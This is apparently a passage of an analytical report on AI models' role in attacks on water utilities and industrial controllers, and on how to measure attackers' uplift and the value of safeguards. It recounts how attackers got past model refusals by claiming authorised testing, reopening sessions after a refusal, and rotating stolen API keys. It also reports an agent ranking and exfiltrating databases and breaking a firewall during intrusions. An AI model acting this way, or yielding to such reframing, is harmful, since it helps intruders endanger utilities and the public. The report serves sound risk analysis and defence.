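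The attacker asked Claude for a broad search but did not specifically ask it to look for industrial equipment. Claude included such equipment among the things worth finding. The attacker showed no meaningful knowledge of industrial equipment, so the gateway might have gone unnoticed without Claude.

Dragos concluded that the models had reduced the time and skill the attacker needed but had added no new ability to attack control systems. It also said it had not seen AI attack industrial systems by itself. Far more criminals know how to attack office networks than industrial ones, and Dragos's main worry is that a model that recognises industrial equipment could lead many of these office-network attackers to it. In *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk*, WaterISAC, the water sector's information-sharing body, also expects more attackers to be able to target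 these systems.

In Assante and Lee's terms, Claude helped with the intrusion but not with the engineering. If a login attempt had worked, the attacker might have caused simple disruption, such as the tank overflow at Muleshoe. A more specific effect would have required knowledge of Monterrey's pumps and pipes, and the case gives no evidence on whether Claude could have supplied it.

### How the safeguards behaved

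Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) reports that the attacker claimed to be doing legitimate security testing but also wanted Claude to hide the traces. Claude at first objected that an authorised tester documents such work and has no need to conceal it. It sensibly judged the request by what the attacker wanted done rather than by the reason given. The attacker then changed approach, and Claude executed thousands of commands on government networks. SOCRadar, a security company, estimates that roughly 40 minutes passed between the refusal and live execution.

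Anthropic called this a jailbreak and said the attacker had kept testing Claude until an attempt worked. Claude still refused some requests later in the campaign. Anthropic investigated Gambit's findings, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts. It isn't clear whether the company had noticed the campaign before Gambit did. Anthropic also said Claude Opus 4.6, then one of its newest models, had probes that could disrupt this kind of misuse.

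In February, OpenAI said that the attacker had tried to use its models in ways that broke its rules, that the models had refused, and that it had banned the accounts involved. In May, a spokesperson told Infosecurity Magazine (*OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos*) that the attacker had used GPT-4.1 to analyse and summarise material from the compromised systems. OpenAI described that kind of analysis as inherently dual use.

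Both statements could be true if the models refused to help with hacking but agreed to summarise documents. But Gambit disputes that they refused, saying ChatGPT also advised the attacker on moving through networks and the chances of detection. Even if OpenAI is right, summarising can be a large part of the help, and a request to summarise an engineering file looks the same whether an employee or a thief sends it.

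### AI-written programs for Siemens controllers

Seven months after Monterrey, US officials described attackers who were interested in industrial controllers from the start. NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) covers five series of PLCs, including one with versions used for safety functions. The US National Security Agency announced the advisory on 19 August (NSA, 2026). The agencies report some activity as fact and present other points as judgements or warnings.

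| Subject | Reported as happening | Inferred or possible |
|---|---|---|
| Use of AI | Attackers use AI to write attack scripts from public information | AI dramatically reduces the expertise and time needed |
| Activity | Attackers search for exposed controllers, and read and write data on them | They are probably refining their methods and preparing to disrupt operations |
| Harm | None described | Stopped processes, damaged equipment, injuries |

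The agencies don't name the attackers, the AI model or any victims, and they don't explain how they know that AI wrote the scripts. They may have good reasons for withholding this, but outsiders can't check the claim without it. Outsiders also can't tell whether the model refused at any point, or whether it was hosted or ran on the attackers' own machines.

The scripts rely on known flaws, weak or missing passwords and freely available software. A competent programmer could presumably have written them, so AI would again have saved time and lowered the skill needed. That fits what outside experts say in Axios' *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (2026). Markus Mueller of the industrial security company Nozomi Networks said attackers might once have had to obtain a device or pore over its manuals before targeting it.

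CyberScoop reports on malware meant to sabotage chlorine levels at Israeli water plants, and says the malware's developers appeared to have used AI. A Dragos analyst called the code broken and said it showed little or no knowledge of industrial systems. AI can help someone produce malware that includes the names of a water plant's parts, but the malware may not work on a real plant.

### Refused once, then helped in a new session

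Gambit published three more cases in August 2026. In the first, a suspected ransomware operator used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as an agent during late-June intrusions into six organisations, including an Australian energy utility. Help Net Security's *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing* reports that Claude searched networks for useful servers, wrote scripts and changed firewall rules. At one victim, the operator asked which databases mattered most. Claude ranked them, prepared copies of two and transferred one to the operator.

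At the energy utility, Claude tried to change a firewall's settings. When its first attempts failed, it loaded an edited configuration, and the firewall became unreachable. The attacker presumably didn't want that, since an outage attracts attention. In other intrusions, AI left revealing labels and descriptions on victims' systems. Gambit describes no activity involving the utility's industrial equipment, but the firewall outage shows how an agent's mistake could disrupt a victim's systems.

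In another of the operator's intrusions, Claude refused to continue after finding that it was working on an organisation's live systems without confirmed permission. The operator started a new session, claimed to be authorised and repeated the request, and Claude complied.

The first refusal was correct and based on good evidence. In the new session, Claude lacked that evidence and had only a claim it couldn't check. Yang and colleagues found that a refusal tends to make models more cautious later in the same conversation, but that starting a new conversation removes this effect. So an attacker loses little by being refused, as long as the account stays open.

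A reviewer who compared the two stored conversations could notice the same request repeated with a new justification. But an honest tester whom Claude wrongly refused might also try again this way, and without the vetting that comes with trusted access, the reviewer would struggle to tell the tester from an attacker.

Gambit's second case, a group it calls Zerofot, shows how stolen keys can weaken account bans. The group's operator used OpenAI's and Anthropic's coding tools to build a program that searched the internet for carelessly exposed passwords and keys, and told OpenAI's tool that the work was an authorised exercise. In seven weeks the operation collected 2,975 working credentials from 1,742 machines. Some were for AI services, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's. An attacker with such keys can use a model through another customer's account and switch to another key if the provider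 closes that account.

The third case was an attack program that installs cryptocurrency-mining software on other people's servers. While running, it queries a DeepSeek model to advise its operator on managing the hacked machines.

These cases don't test the safeguards on Anthropic's most capable public models. The ransomware operator used Sonnet 4.6 while Fable 5 was offline, and the Monterrey intrusion happened months before Fable's release. Fable 5.2 might refuse many more of a similar operator's requests, but Anthropic's older models were still useful enough for these intrusions.

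### Attacks on water systems without any sign of AI

Late in July 2026, attackers began disrupting small water utilities in the United States. According to the FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents since 27 July. The attackers connected to internet-exposed controllers and changed settings and passwords, which left staff unable to monitor or control the equipment. Some utilities lost water pressure or had flooding. At least one found that someone had altered its control programs.

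In a 30 July alert, CISA (2026) also reported that the attacks had led to boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation. Many of the controllers were connected through cellular modems, including some that contractors or suppliers had installed and the utilities had not recorded. SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* reports that the agency counted more than 100 exposed systems that attackers had targeted in July, with reports from at least 12 states, and said that none of the attacks had caused significant disruption. More than 30 of the affected systems were in Minnesota. The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, at George Mason University, reports that officials found no evidence of unsafe drinking water.

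Neither the FBI and EPA notice nor the CISA alert mentions AI, and the attackers didn't need it to get in. As at Aliquippa, anyone who looked for the controllers could reach them. The FBI and EPA suggest that so many utilities could be hit in a few days because outside contractors had given several victims similar network arrangements. An attacker who had worked out one could repeat the method at the next, even without automation.

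The AI-written scripts in the Siemens advisory are not evidence that AI played a part in the water attacks. Both cases involved industrial controllers in the same summer, but when the FBI and EPA issued their notice about the attacks, the FBI had seen this behaviour only on certain controllers made by Rockwell Automation, not Siemens.

*What we know so far about the hacking campaign* (Jones, 2026) reports that suspicion fell on groups linked to Iran. An official advisory of 22 July had already described Iranian hackers changing controllers' programs so that a system could become unsafe without alerting its operators (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). That is much more dangerous than locking staff out, because staff who were not alerted would have no reason to switch to manual control.

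Such attacks also take preparation. ThreatRoundup's *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026) summarises research on CyberAv3ngers, the group that attacked Aliquippa, by Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. The group spent 18 months assembling equipment and software for tampering with several manufacturers' controllers and falsifying operators' displays. It still got in through controllers that were reachable from the internet, without using any previously unknown flaw. If AI shortened the work, it would have done so during those 18 months of preparation, which victims can't observe.

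### Iran's use of AI, and the French supermarkets

The evidence that CyberAv3ngers uses AI is stronger than the evidence that AI made any of its attacks possible. In October 2024, OpenAI banned accounts linked to Iranian hackers who had used ChatGPT to learn about industrial equipment and develop code. IntelFusions' *Iranian OT hackers add AI to their attack workflow* (2026) reports that, according to the threat intelligence company Recorded Future, CyberAv3ngers now runs AI tools on its own infrastructure. ynet's *לא רק טילים וכטב"מים* identifies one of the tools as a gateway that connects to several AI models through one interface.

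With a gateway like that, a ban by one company matters less, because the group can switch to another model, perhaps an open-weight one that no developer can monitor.

On 11 and 12 October 2026, someone changed the defrost settings of refrigeration controllers at more than 700 shops in France. The attack caused fires, damaged equipment and spoiled food worth an estimated tens of millions of euros. France blamed a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Recorded Future thinks CyberAv3ngers is probably part of that unit, but has not independently connected the group's infrastructure to the French attack.

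Claims about AI in this attack go further than the published evidence. Freedom Bunker's *Chinese-Built AI Hacking Machine Lets Any Idiot Infiltrate Systems* (2026) reports that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said Iran had used a Chinese model but offered no evidence, and that Chinese state media denied it. ynet reports possible links between the hackers' tools and servers running Claude, but says nobody has shown that the hackers used Claude in the attacks. Sabin (2026), in *Iran's hackers are gearing up for AI-powered disruption*, reports that researchers have found evidence of Iranian hackers using AI for attacks on critical infrastructure.

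AI could plausibly have helped. Researchers at Claroty, an industrial security company, used AI to reproduce about six months of their own work on industrial refrigeration in 28 minutes, according to ynet. But reproducing a known result is easier than finding it, and the attackers may have had refrigeration engineers of their own. The attack did a lot of damage by repeating a simple change of settings hundreds of times. An attacker who can reach that many devices may not need the kind of engineering that went into Stuxnet.

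### More automation since Monterrey

Dragos found in May that AI wasn't attacking industrial systems by itself, but attackers' tools have changed since then. ARTEX, a hacking agent that a Chinese engineer released in July, turns a goal in plain language into a series of actions with little further input. Freedom Bunker quotes an FBI warning that attackers have used it against energy companies, among many others, and in some cases gained privileged access in under three hours. IntelFusions reports nearly 3,000 servers running ARTEX in November, twice as many as a month earlier.

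ARTEX can use Claude, GPT or various open-weight models. The FBI found that Chinese models were the most common on attackers' machines. It found that DeepSeek's fast, cheap models dominated, partly because they showed no noticeable guardrails for this kind of work. This suggests that refusals by closed models push some attackers elsewhere. The best-known ARTEX cases involve company accounts and stolen data rather than control systems, so Dragos's conclusion may still hold for industrial equipment. But an agent that breaks into office networks this quickly could reach many more gateways like the one in Monterrey.

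### Why these cases are hard to generalise from

There are only a few documented cases, and investigators found the most detailed ones because the attackers were careless. Gambit discovered the Mexican campaign when it found publicly accessible evidence, including long conversations with Claude. Attackers who protect their files or run a model privately are less likely to appear in this record. They may also be more skilled. Cisco's threat research group, Talos, finds that sophisticated attackers gain the most from AI, while some others get substandard results.

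That seems to conflict with the claim that AI mainly helps beginners, but Monterrey suggests both could be true. The attacker was a beginner with industrial systems but clearly able to run a large campaign against office networks, and Claude supplied the industrial knowledge the attacker lacked. A beginner at both might have got much less.

Most of the accounts come from companies that sell cybersecurity. Gambit published its Mexican findings on the day it announced $61 million in funding. Dragos recommends that utilities monitor their industrial networks, and sells a product for doing so. Its account is still fairly persuasive, because it plays down the idea of autonomous AI attacks even though promoting that idea would presumably help its sales. Reported victims don't always confirm the companies' accounts. The state of Jalisco denied the breach that Gambit described, and Mexico's electoral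 institute said it had found no unauthorised access in recent months.

It is also hard to say what the attackers would have achieved without a model. eSecurity Planet's *Russian-Speaking Hackers Used Cursor AI in Attacks on Seven Companies, Report Says* recounts that Gambit's Eyal Sela told Reuters AI had probably made one group of hackers "30, 40, 50 percent faster". At those speeds, ten hours of work would take roughly six and a half to eight. Dragos described a much larger gain, from days or weeks to hours, but it was referring to writing tools, while Sela was referring to whole intrusions. Both are investigators' estimates, and nobody timed the same attackers working without AI.

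This sort of evidence almost never shows refusals that worked. Suppose 100 people ask a model to help them break into a utility, and it refuses them all. Ninety give up, but ten get around the refusal and attack. Investigators studying those ten intrusions would see only failed refusals, even though refusing had stopped 90% of the people who asked. The real proportions are unknown. Both refusals described in Gambit's reports came to light because the attacker carried on and left traces at a victim.

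Developers can see which attempts ended in a refusal, but they can't easily tell whether the person gave up, went to another company's model or was never a threat. They also have an interest in how the numbers look. Anthropic and OpenAI could each use the conversations they store to count the users who were refused and then repeated the request in a new session. That count would be more informative than another list of banned accounts.

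## How much more can an attacker do with a model than without one?

Uplift is how much further an attacker gets with a model than without one. The attacker at the Monterrey water utility used Claude, and nobody can rerun the intrusion to see how far the same person would have got with a search engine instead. Even a careful experiment can give very different figures for uplift, depending on what the researchers compare the model with.

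### Choosing a baseline

Suppose 20 out of 100 people manage to break into a test network using a search engine, and 35 out of another 100 manage it using a model. The uplift in success rate is 15 percentage points. Uplift can also mean that the job takes less time, such as four hours instead of eight, or less skill, so that a technician can do what used to take a specialist.

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) proposes measuring all three, along with how easily a model can repeat a job on more targets. The paper distinguishes capability uplift, which lets more people launch sophisticated attacks, from throughput uplift, which makes attacks faster and more numerous. Booz Allen's factory test, in which one run did work that used to take several specialists days, is mostly evidence of throughput uplift.

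An estimate of how much a model helps an attacker depends as much on the baseline as on the measure. Suppose, using an invented figure, that someone who wants to rewrite the control program of a town's pumping station would have a 40% chance of success with the best hosted model if it had no safeguards.

| What the attacker would otherwise use | Chance of success with it | Uplift from the hosted model |
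|---|---|---|
| Search engine | 5% | 35 points |
| Existing hacking tools | 10% | 30 points |
| Unrestricted open-weight model | 30% | 10 points |
| Hired specialist | 60% | None |

Hacking tools score low because they can get an intruder into the network but don't explain how the pumps work. The specialist is better than the model, but the model is cheaper and may be easier to find than an engineer willing to commit a crime.

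Developers' safety policies can leave the baseline and the threshold vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one policy for setting its danger level at "material uplift" beyond publicly available research or tools without defining how much uplift is material. The baseline also depends on whether an open-weight model counts as a publicly available tool. In the example, counting it would cut the uplift from 30 or 35 points to 10.

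### What a safeguard takes away

A safeguard's effect is how much the attacker's chance of success falls when they have to use the next best option. If that option is the open-weight model in the table, a perfect safeguard lowers the chance by 10 percentage points, from 40% to 30%, even though the hosted model's uplift over a search engine is 35 points. The safeguard does not lower the chance of success for an attacker who can hire the specialist.

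The value of safeguards depends heavily on how far open-weight models trail the leading commercial ones. AISI's estimate of four to seven months suggests that an attacker who has to use an open-weight model loses fairly little. The attack-planning scores that Yeni Şafak reported, about 90% for the leading commercial models and 36.2% for the best open-weight one, suggest that the attacker loses a lot.

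The next best option may also be the same model after a jailbreak. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) treats safeguards as extra time for the attacker. Suppose a job takes 10 hours with an unrestricted model, 14 with an open-weight model and 40 with a search engine, and finding a jailbreak takes 12. Using the hosted model would take 22 hours including the jailbreak, so the open-weight model is faster, and the safeguards add four hours. If someone publishes a jailbreak that takes an hour to learn, the safeguards add only one hour. An attacker willing to spend 12 hours would have given up before the jailbreak was published, but would now finish in 11.

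Clymer and colleagues put this into a formula for the expected harm in a year:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here *a* is the number of attempts, *D* is the average damage from a successful one, *p(t)* is the chance of success after spending time *t*, and *f(t)* describes how much time different attackers are willing to spend. The developer calculates R for a world without its model and for a world with the safeguarded model, and the difference is the uplift. Safeguards change *p(t)* by adding to the time an attacker needs. For example, if an attacker could reach a given chance of success in 10 hours with the unrestricted model, reaching it with the safeguarded model takes 10 hours plus the time spent getting past the safeguards.

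Clymer and colleagues call their model a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. It covers only novices with less than $30,000, which excludes the state-backed groups behind many of the best-known attacks on industrial plants. It also assumes a fixed number of attempts, so it leaves out people who would never have tried without an AI model.

### What a human trial can show

In a randomised controlled trial, researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without the model. The two groups should then differ, on average, only in whether they have the model, so a large enough difference in their results is probably due to it. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe this as the typical method for human uplift studies, which increasingly inform decisions about whether to release a model.

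Testing a model on its own shows what it can do when researchers set it up well. A beginner might ask the wrong question, believe a wrong answer or give up after an hour. The test also doesn't show how well the beginner would have done without the model.

Incident reports involve real attackers but have no control group. Among the malicious users Anthropic studied, for example, the share it rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56% between two six-month periods. Their use of AI also shifted from getting into systems towards working inside them. AI may have made attackers more dangerous, but the same changes would appear if attackers who were already skilled had started using it.

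A biology study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), has a useful design. It compares novices without AI, novices with it, human experts, and models working alone. If the models alone do better than the novices using them, the novices aren't getting all they could from the models. A better interface, or an agent that does the work itself, could then increase uplift even if the underlying model stayed the same.

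### Trials of people doing cyber tasks

In 2024, Meta ran an early study with 62 employees who volunteered, half of them experts in offensive security (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024, *CYBERSECEVAL 3*). Each spent an hour on a hacking challenge without a language model, then an hour on a similar one with Meta's Llama 3 405B. With the model, novices completed 22% more phases of the attack and experts completed 6% fewer, but neither difference was statistically significant. Everyone used the model in the second hour, so practice in the first could have improved the results, and some volunteers were short of time in the second. The study is now mainly of historical interest because the model is so old.

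RAND ran a much better trial for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026, described in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). RAND randomly gave half of the 157 participants access to AI models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The participants attempted three complete attack chains, and almost nobody finished the harder ones with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among people with technical backgrounds. The increase in completing whole chains was generally not statistically significant.

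There may still have been uplift. If half the participants were novices, 39 with AI and 39 without, the 95% margin of error on the difference between the two groups could be as much as 22 points either way. An 18-point difference could then be chance, but the true uplift could also be as high as 40 points.

AI helped the novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift and think AI gave people some mix of basic skills and motivation to continue. If the same happens outside the laboratory, models may increase the number of people who attempt attacks, an effect Clymer's formula leaves out. Novices who completed a challenge were also 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast, though these differences weren't significant either.

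The trial measured the uplift from models with their safeguards on. Half the participants with AI encountered refusals, and 40% of those participants needed three or more follow-up messages. Models that didn't refuse might have helped more.

A smaller study, *Script Kiddie Uplift* by Che, Poveda and colleagues, did find a significant effect. In it, 38 novices made 101 attempts at eight tasks, some with code written by mid-2025 models and some with only the internet. People with the code got 0.88 steps further on average (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71). When the researchers analysed the effect task by task, they estimated a 59% chance that a randomly chosen person with the code would outperform one without it, but the interval (46% to 72%) included the 50% expected if the code made no difference.

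Weaker participants in that study seemed to gain the most, closing 47% of the gap to the top performers on average. Some of that gain could be chance, because people who do unusually badly once tend to do better the next time.

Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* (2026) covers a much larger comparison, a contest with 120 AI-assisted teams and 958 human-only teams. About 73% of the AI-assisted teams solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the human-only teams. The AI-assisted teams' solve rate was 3.2 times as high overall but 1.69 times as high among the top 5% of teams, and the best human-only team beat the best AI-assisted one. Teams chose whether to use AI, so those that did may already have been more skilled or more committed. The smaller advantage among top teams still fits the trials, in which beginners seemed to gain most.

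Models can help defenders too. *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and Baruwal Chhetri, 2025) studied 58 people, 34 looking for phishing emails and 24 for intrusions. With a model's help, the first group flagged fewer harmless emails as phishing, and the second missed fewer intrusions. If defenders gain as much as attackers, a model could make attackers more skilled without making their attacks more successful.

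### How quickly the results went out of date

In June 2026, a month after publishing the trial, RAND published a follow-up, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a coding agent, using Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The person running it used no meaningful knowledge of hacking and mainly stepped in when a process got stuck. Almost all the human participants in the trial had failed the harder challenges, even with eight hours.

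This wasn't another human trial, so it didn't measure uplift directly. But if a novice can install the agent and it doesn't refuse, the uplift on the harder challenges could be close to 100 points. Moving from a chatbot to an agent probably matters as much as the newer models, because a novice no longer has to understand each answer and act on it.

In at least one case, a model's attack was faster and cheaper because it used progress that a different model had left on the target system. The targets also had known weaknesses and nobody defending them. Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include active defenders, and they note that their own tests leave out any help AI gives to defenders.

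None of these trials includes an industrial control system, and nobody seems to have published one that does. RAND's challenges covered networks, operating systems and software flaws. The results are relevant to whether a model would help someone break into a utility, but they give almost no indication of whether it would help them damage the utility's pumps.

### Does lack of know-how limit the damage?

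An attacker who can reach a controller may still not know what to do with it. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (August 2026) argues that this is why destructive attacks have stayed rare. It draws on research by the security company Kaspersky, which surveyed about 40 attacks on industrial organisations in the second quarter of 2026. Only a handful reached machinery, and Kaspersky's researchers described many attempts as "timid, lazy, or clumsy".

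The article contrasts two attacks on Israeli targets. An intruder who evidently understood refrigeration destroyed the compressors at a food producer, and engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system. The developers of the broken malware aimed at water plants had finished the part that spread it but not the part that would operate a valve. The contrast supports the argument, but imperfectly, because an ordinary programming error also stopped the malware before it could try anything, so its developers lacked more than engineering knowledge.

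Georgetown University researchers made a similar argument before today's language models existed. Cary and Cebul (2020), in *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning*, say that a precise attack requires "process comprehension", a nearly complete understanding of the industrial system. To burst a pipeline, for instance, an attacker has to know how much pressure it can take, which pumps feed that section and which safety devices would intervene. Factories that make the same product may have quite different control systems, so an attacker has to repeat much of this work for each site.

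Machine learning was once expected to make good attackers better but not to help weak ones, because attackers would have to steal a plant's operating records before they could use it to model the plant and rehearse. That prediction may no longer hold, because a language model already contains broad engineering knowledge. Part of the reasoning still applies, since a general model lacks the layout of a particular plant. Some obstacles also don't depend on knowledge, such as a mechanical relief valve with no network connection, which will open however well the attacker understands the pipeline.

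Physical damage may also be rare for other reasons. TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes* cites the security company Waterfall, which counted only 57 cyberattacks with physical effects worldwide in 2025. Paddy Harrington, an analyst at Forrester, told TechTarget that organised criminals want money and that hurting people is bad for business. In the same article, Dragos reports that several hacking groups are now studying how control loops work and stealing configuration files and alarm data. These groups are getting process knowledge by spying, so a model may mostly save them time.

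The French supermarket attack is also a problem for the argument, because once someone knew which setting to change, the same simple change worked at hundreds of shops.

### Entry and physical effect

Suppose an attacker has a 30% chance of getting into a plant's control network and, once inside, a 2% chance of causing the physical effect they planned. The overall chance is 0.30 × 0.02, or 0.6%. The table, which also uses invented numbers, shows how help with each stage would change the overall chance.

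| What the model improves | Entry | Planned effect after entry | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 2% | 0.6% |
| Entry | 60% | 2% | 1.2% |
| Process knowledge | 30% | 20% | 6% |
| Both | 60% | 20% | 12% |

Doubling the chance of success at either stage doubles the overall chance, but entry has much less room to improve. Even an attacker who always got in would succeed only 2% of the time without better engineering. So if the process-knowledge argument is right, a developer should worry more about a model that explains how a plant works than about one that writes slightly better phishing emails.

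The priority reverses for simple disruption, where help with getting in matters more than help with understanding the process. Suppose an attacker who only wants to stop a pump has a 30% chance of getting in and, once inside, an 80% chance of stopping it. The overall chance of success is 24%. Doubling the chance of entry raises it to 48%, while perfect process knowledge raises it only to 30%. Attacks on small water utilities have mostly been of this kind, so ordinary hacking help may matter more in those attacks.

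An attacker can also make up for limited knowledge by attacking more targets. Someone who attacks ten plants with a 0.6% chance of success at each has about a 5.8% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts are independent. That is close to the 6% chance from better engineering at one plant. But if each attack needs months of custom preparation, the attacker can't try ten plants unless a model shortens that work too.

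How much the safeguards help still depends on what the attacker could do without the hosted model. If an open-weight model could raise the chance of the planned effect to 15%, the attacker would succeed 4.5% of the time without the hosted model. Safeguards on the hosted model would then remove 1.5 of the 5.4 percentage points that the hosted model adds.

Rodriguez and colleagues use similar reasoning when they look for bottlenecks, the stages of an attack that take the most time, effort or expertise. A model that makes a bottleneck easier to get through expands what attackers can do more than a model that speeds up an easy step. Their seven typical attacks include phishing, malware and attacks on websites, but none centres on changing an industrial process, so they can't be used to find the bottleneck in an attack on a waterworks.

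Attackers also have to find the model worth using. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) argues that an assessment should cover whether attackers adopt a model, what it saves them and how much harm could follow. In Forescout's experiment, for example, the researchers thought that the cost and expertise needed to adapt an exploit with AI would, for now, make this approach less attractive than easier alternatives. But TechRadar's *AI is getting closer to being able to exploit OT* points out that a few hundred dollars is a trivial amount for a state.

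### The case that models now supply the know-how

Katell Thielemann, an analyst at Gartner, told TechTarget that anyone determined enough can now learn about control loops, because AI can read publicly available technical drawings and process manuals. Help Net Security describes the Monterrey case as the start of this, but recognising an industrial gateway, as Claude did there, takes much less knowledge than working out what would ruin a compressor.

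*PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, August 2026) provides much stronger evidence. The experiment connected four commercial PLCs to simulated processes involving tanks and heating. It gave AI agents network access to a controller, a description of the process and a harmful condition to produce. The agents had to work out how to communicate with the controller and which of its values affected the process. To succeed, they had to keep the process in the harmful condition for 30 seconds while the control program worked against them.

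The models succeeded in 75 of 240 runs, or 31%. The best model, GPT-5.5, succeeded in 38 of 48. It changed a value that affected the process in 40 of those runs and succeeded in all but two of the 40, so the engineering rarely stopped it.

Across the five models, 98 runs failed because the agent couldn't communicate with the controller, while 62 changed a relevant value but couldn't sustain the harmful condition. Information about the particular plant still helps. In a further comparison, agents with more detailed data about the process succeeded 64.0% of the time after changing a relevant value, compared with 44.2% for agents with less.

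The open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro succeeded in five of 48 runs. If it were an attacker's best alternative to GPT-5.5, perfect safeguards on GPT-5.5 would lower the attacker's chance of success from 79% to 10%. Newer open-weight models, which Zhou and colleagues did not test, might narrow that gap considerably.

The 79% doesn't belong in the two-stage example. The researchers told the agents which condition to produce, and choosing a condition that will do real damage is a large part of process knowledge. The intruder at the Israeli food producer, for example, had to know what would destroy a compressor as well as how to make it happen. The simulated processes were also far simpler than a waterworks, and no operators could intervene. Finally, the experiment had no human participants, so it measured what the agents could do rather than how much they would add to a person's abilities, and an experienced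 control engineer might have succeeded every time without them.

A trial using the same equipment could fill that gap. Researchers could recruit people who know computer security but have never worked in a plant, and give them the process description without naming a harmful condition. One group would have only manuals and a search engine, another an open-weight model, and a third an unrestricted version of the best hosted model. The difference in results between the first and third groups would measure the hosted model's uplift over a search engine, and the difference between the second and third would be the most its safeguards could reduce that uplift.
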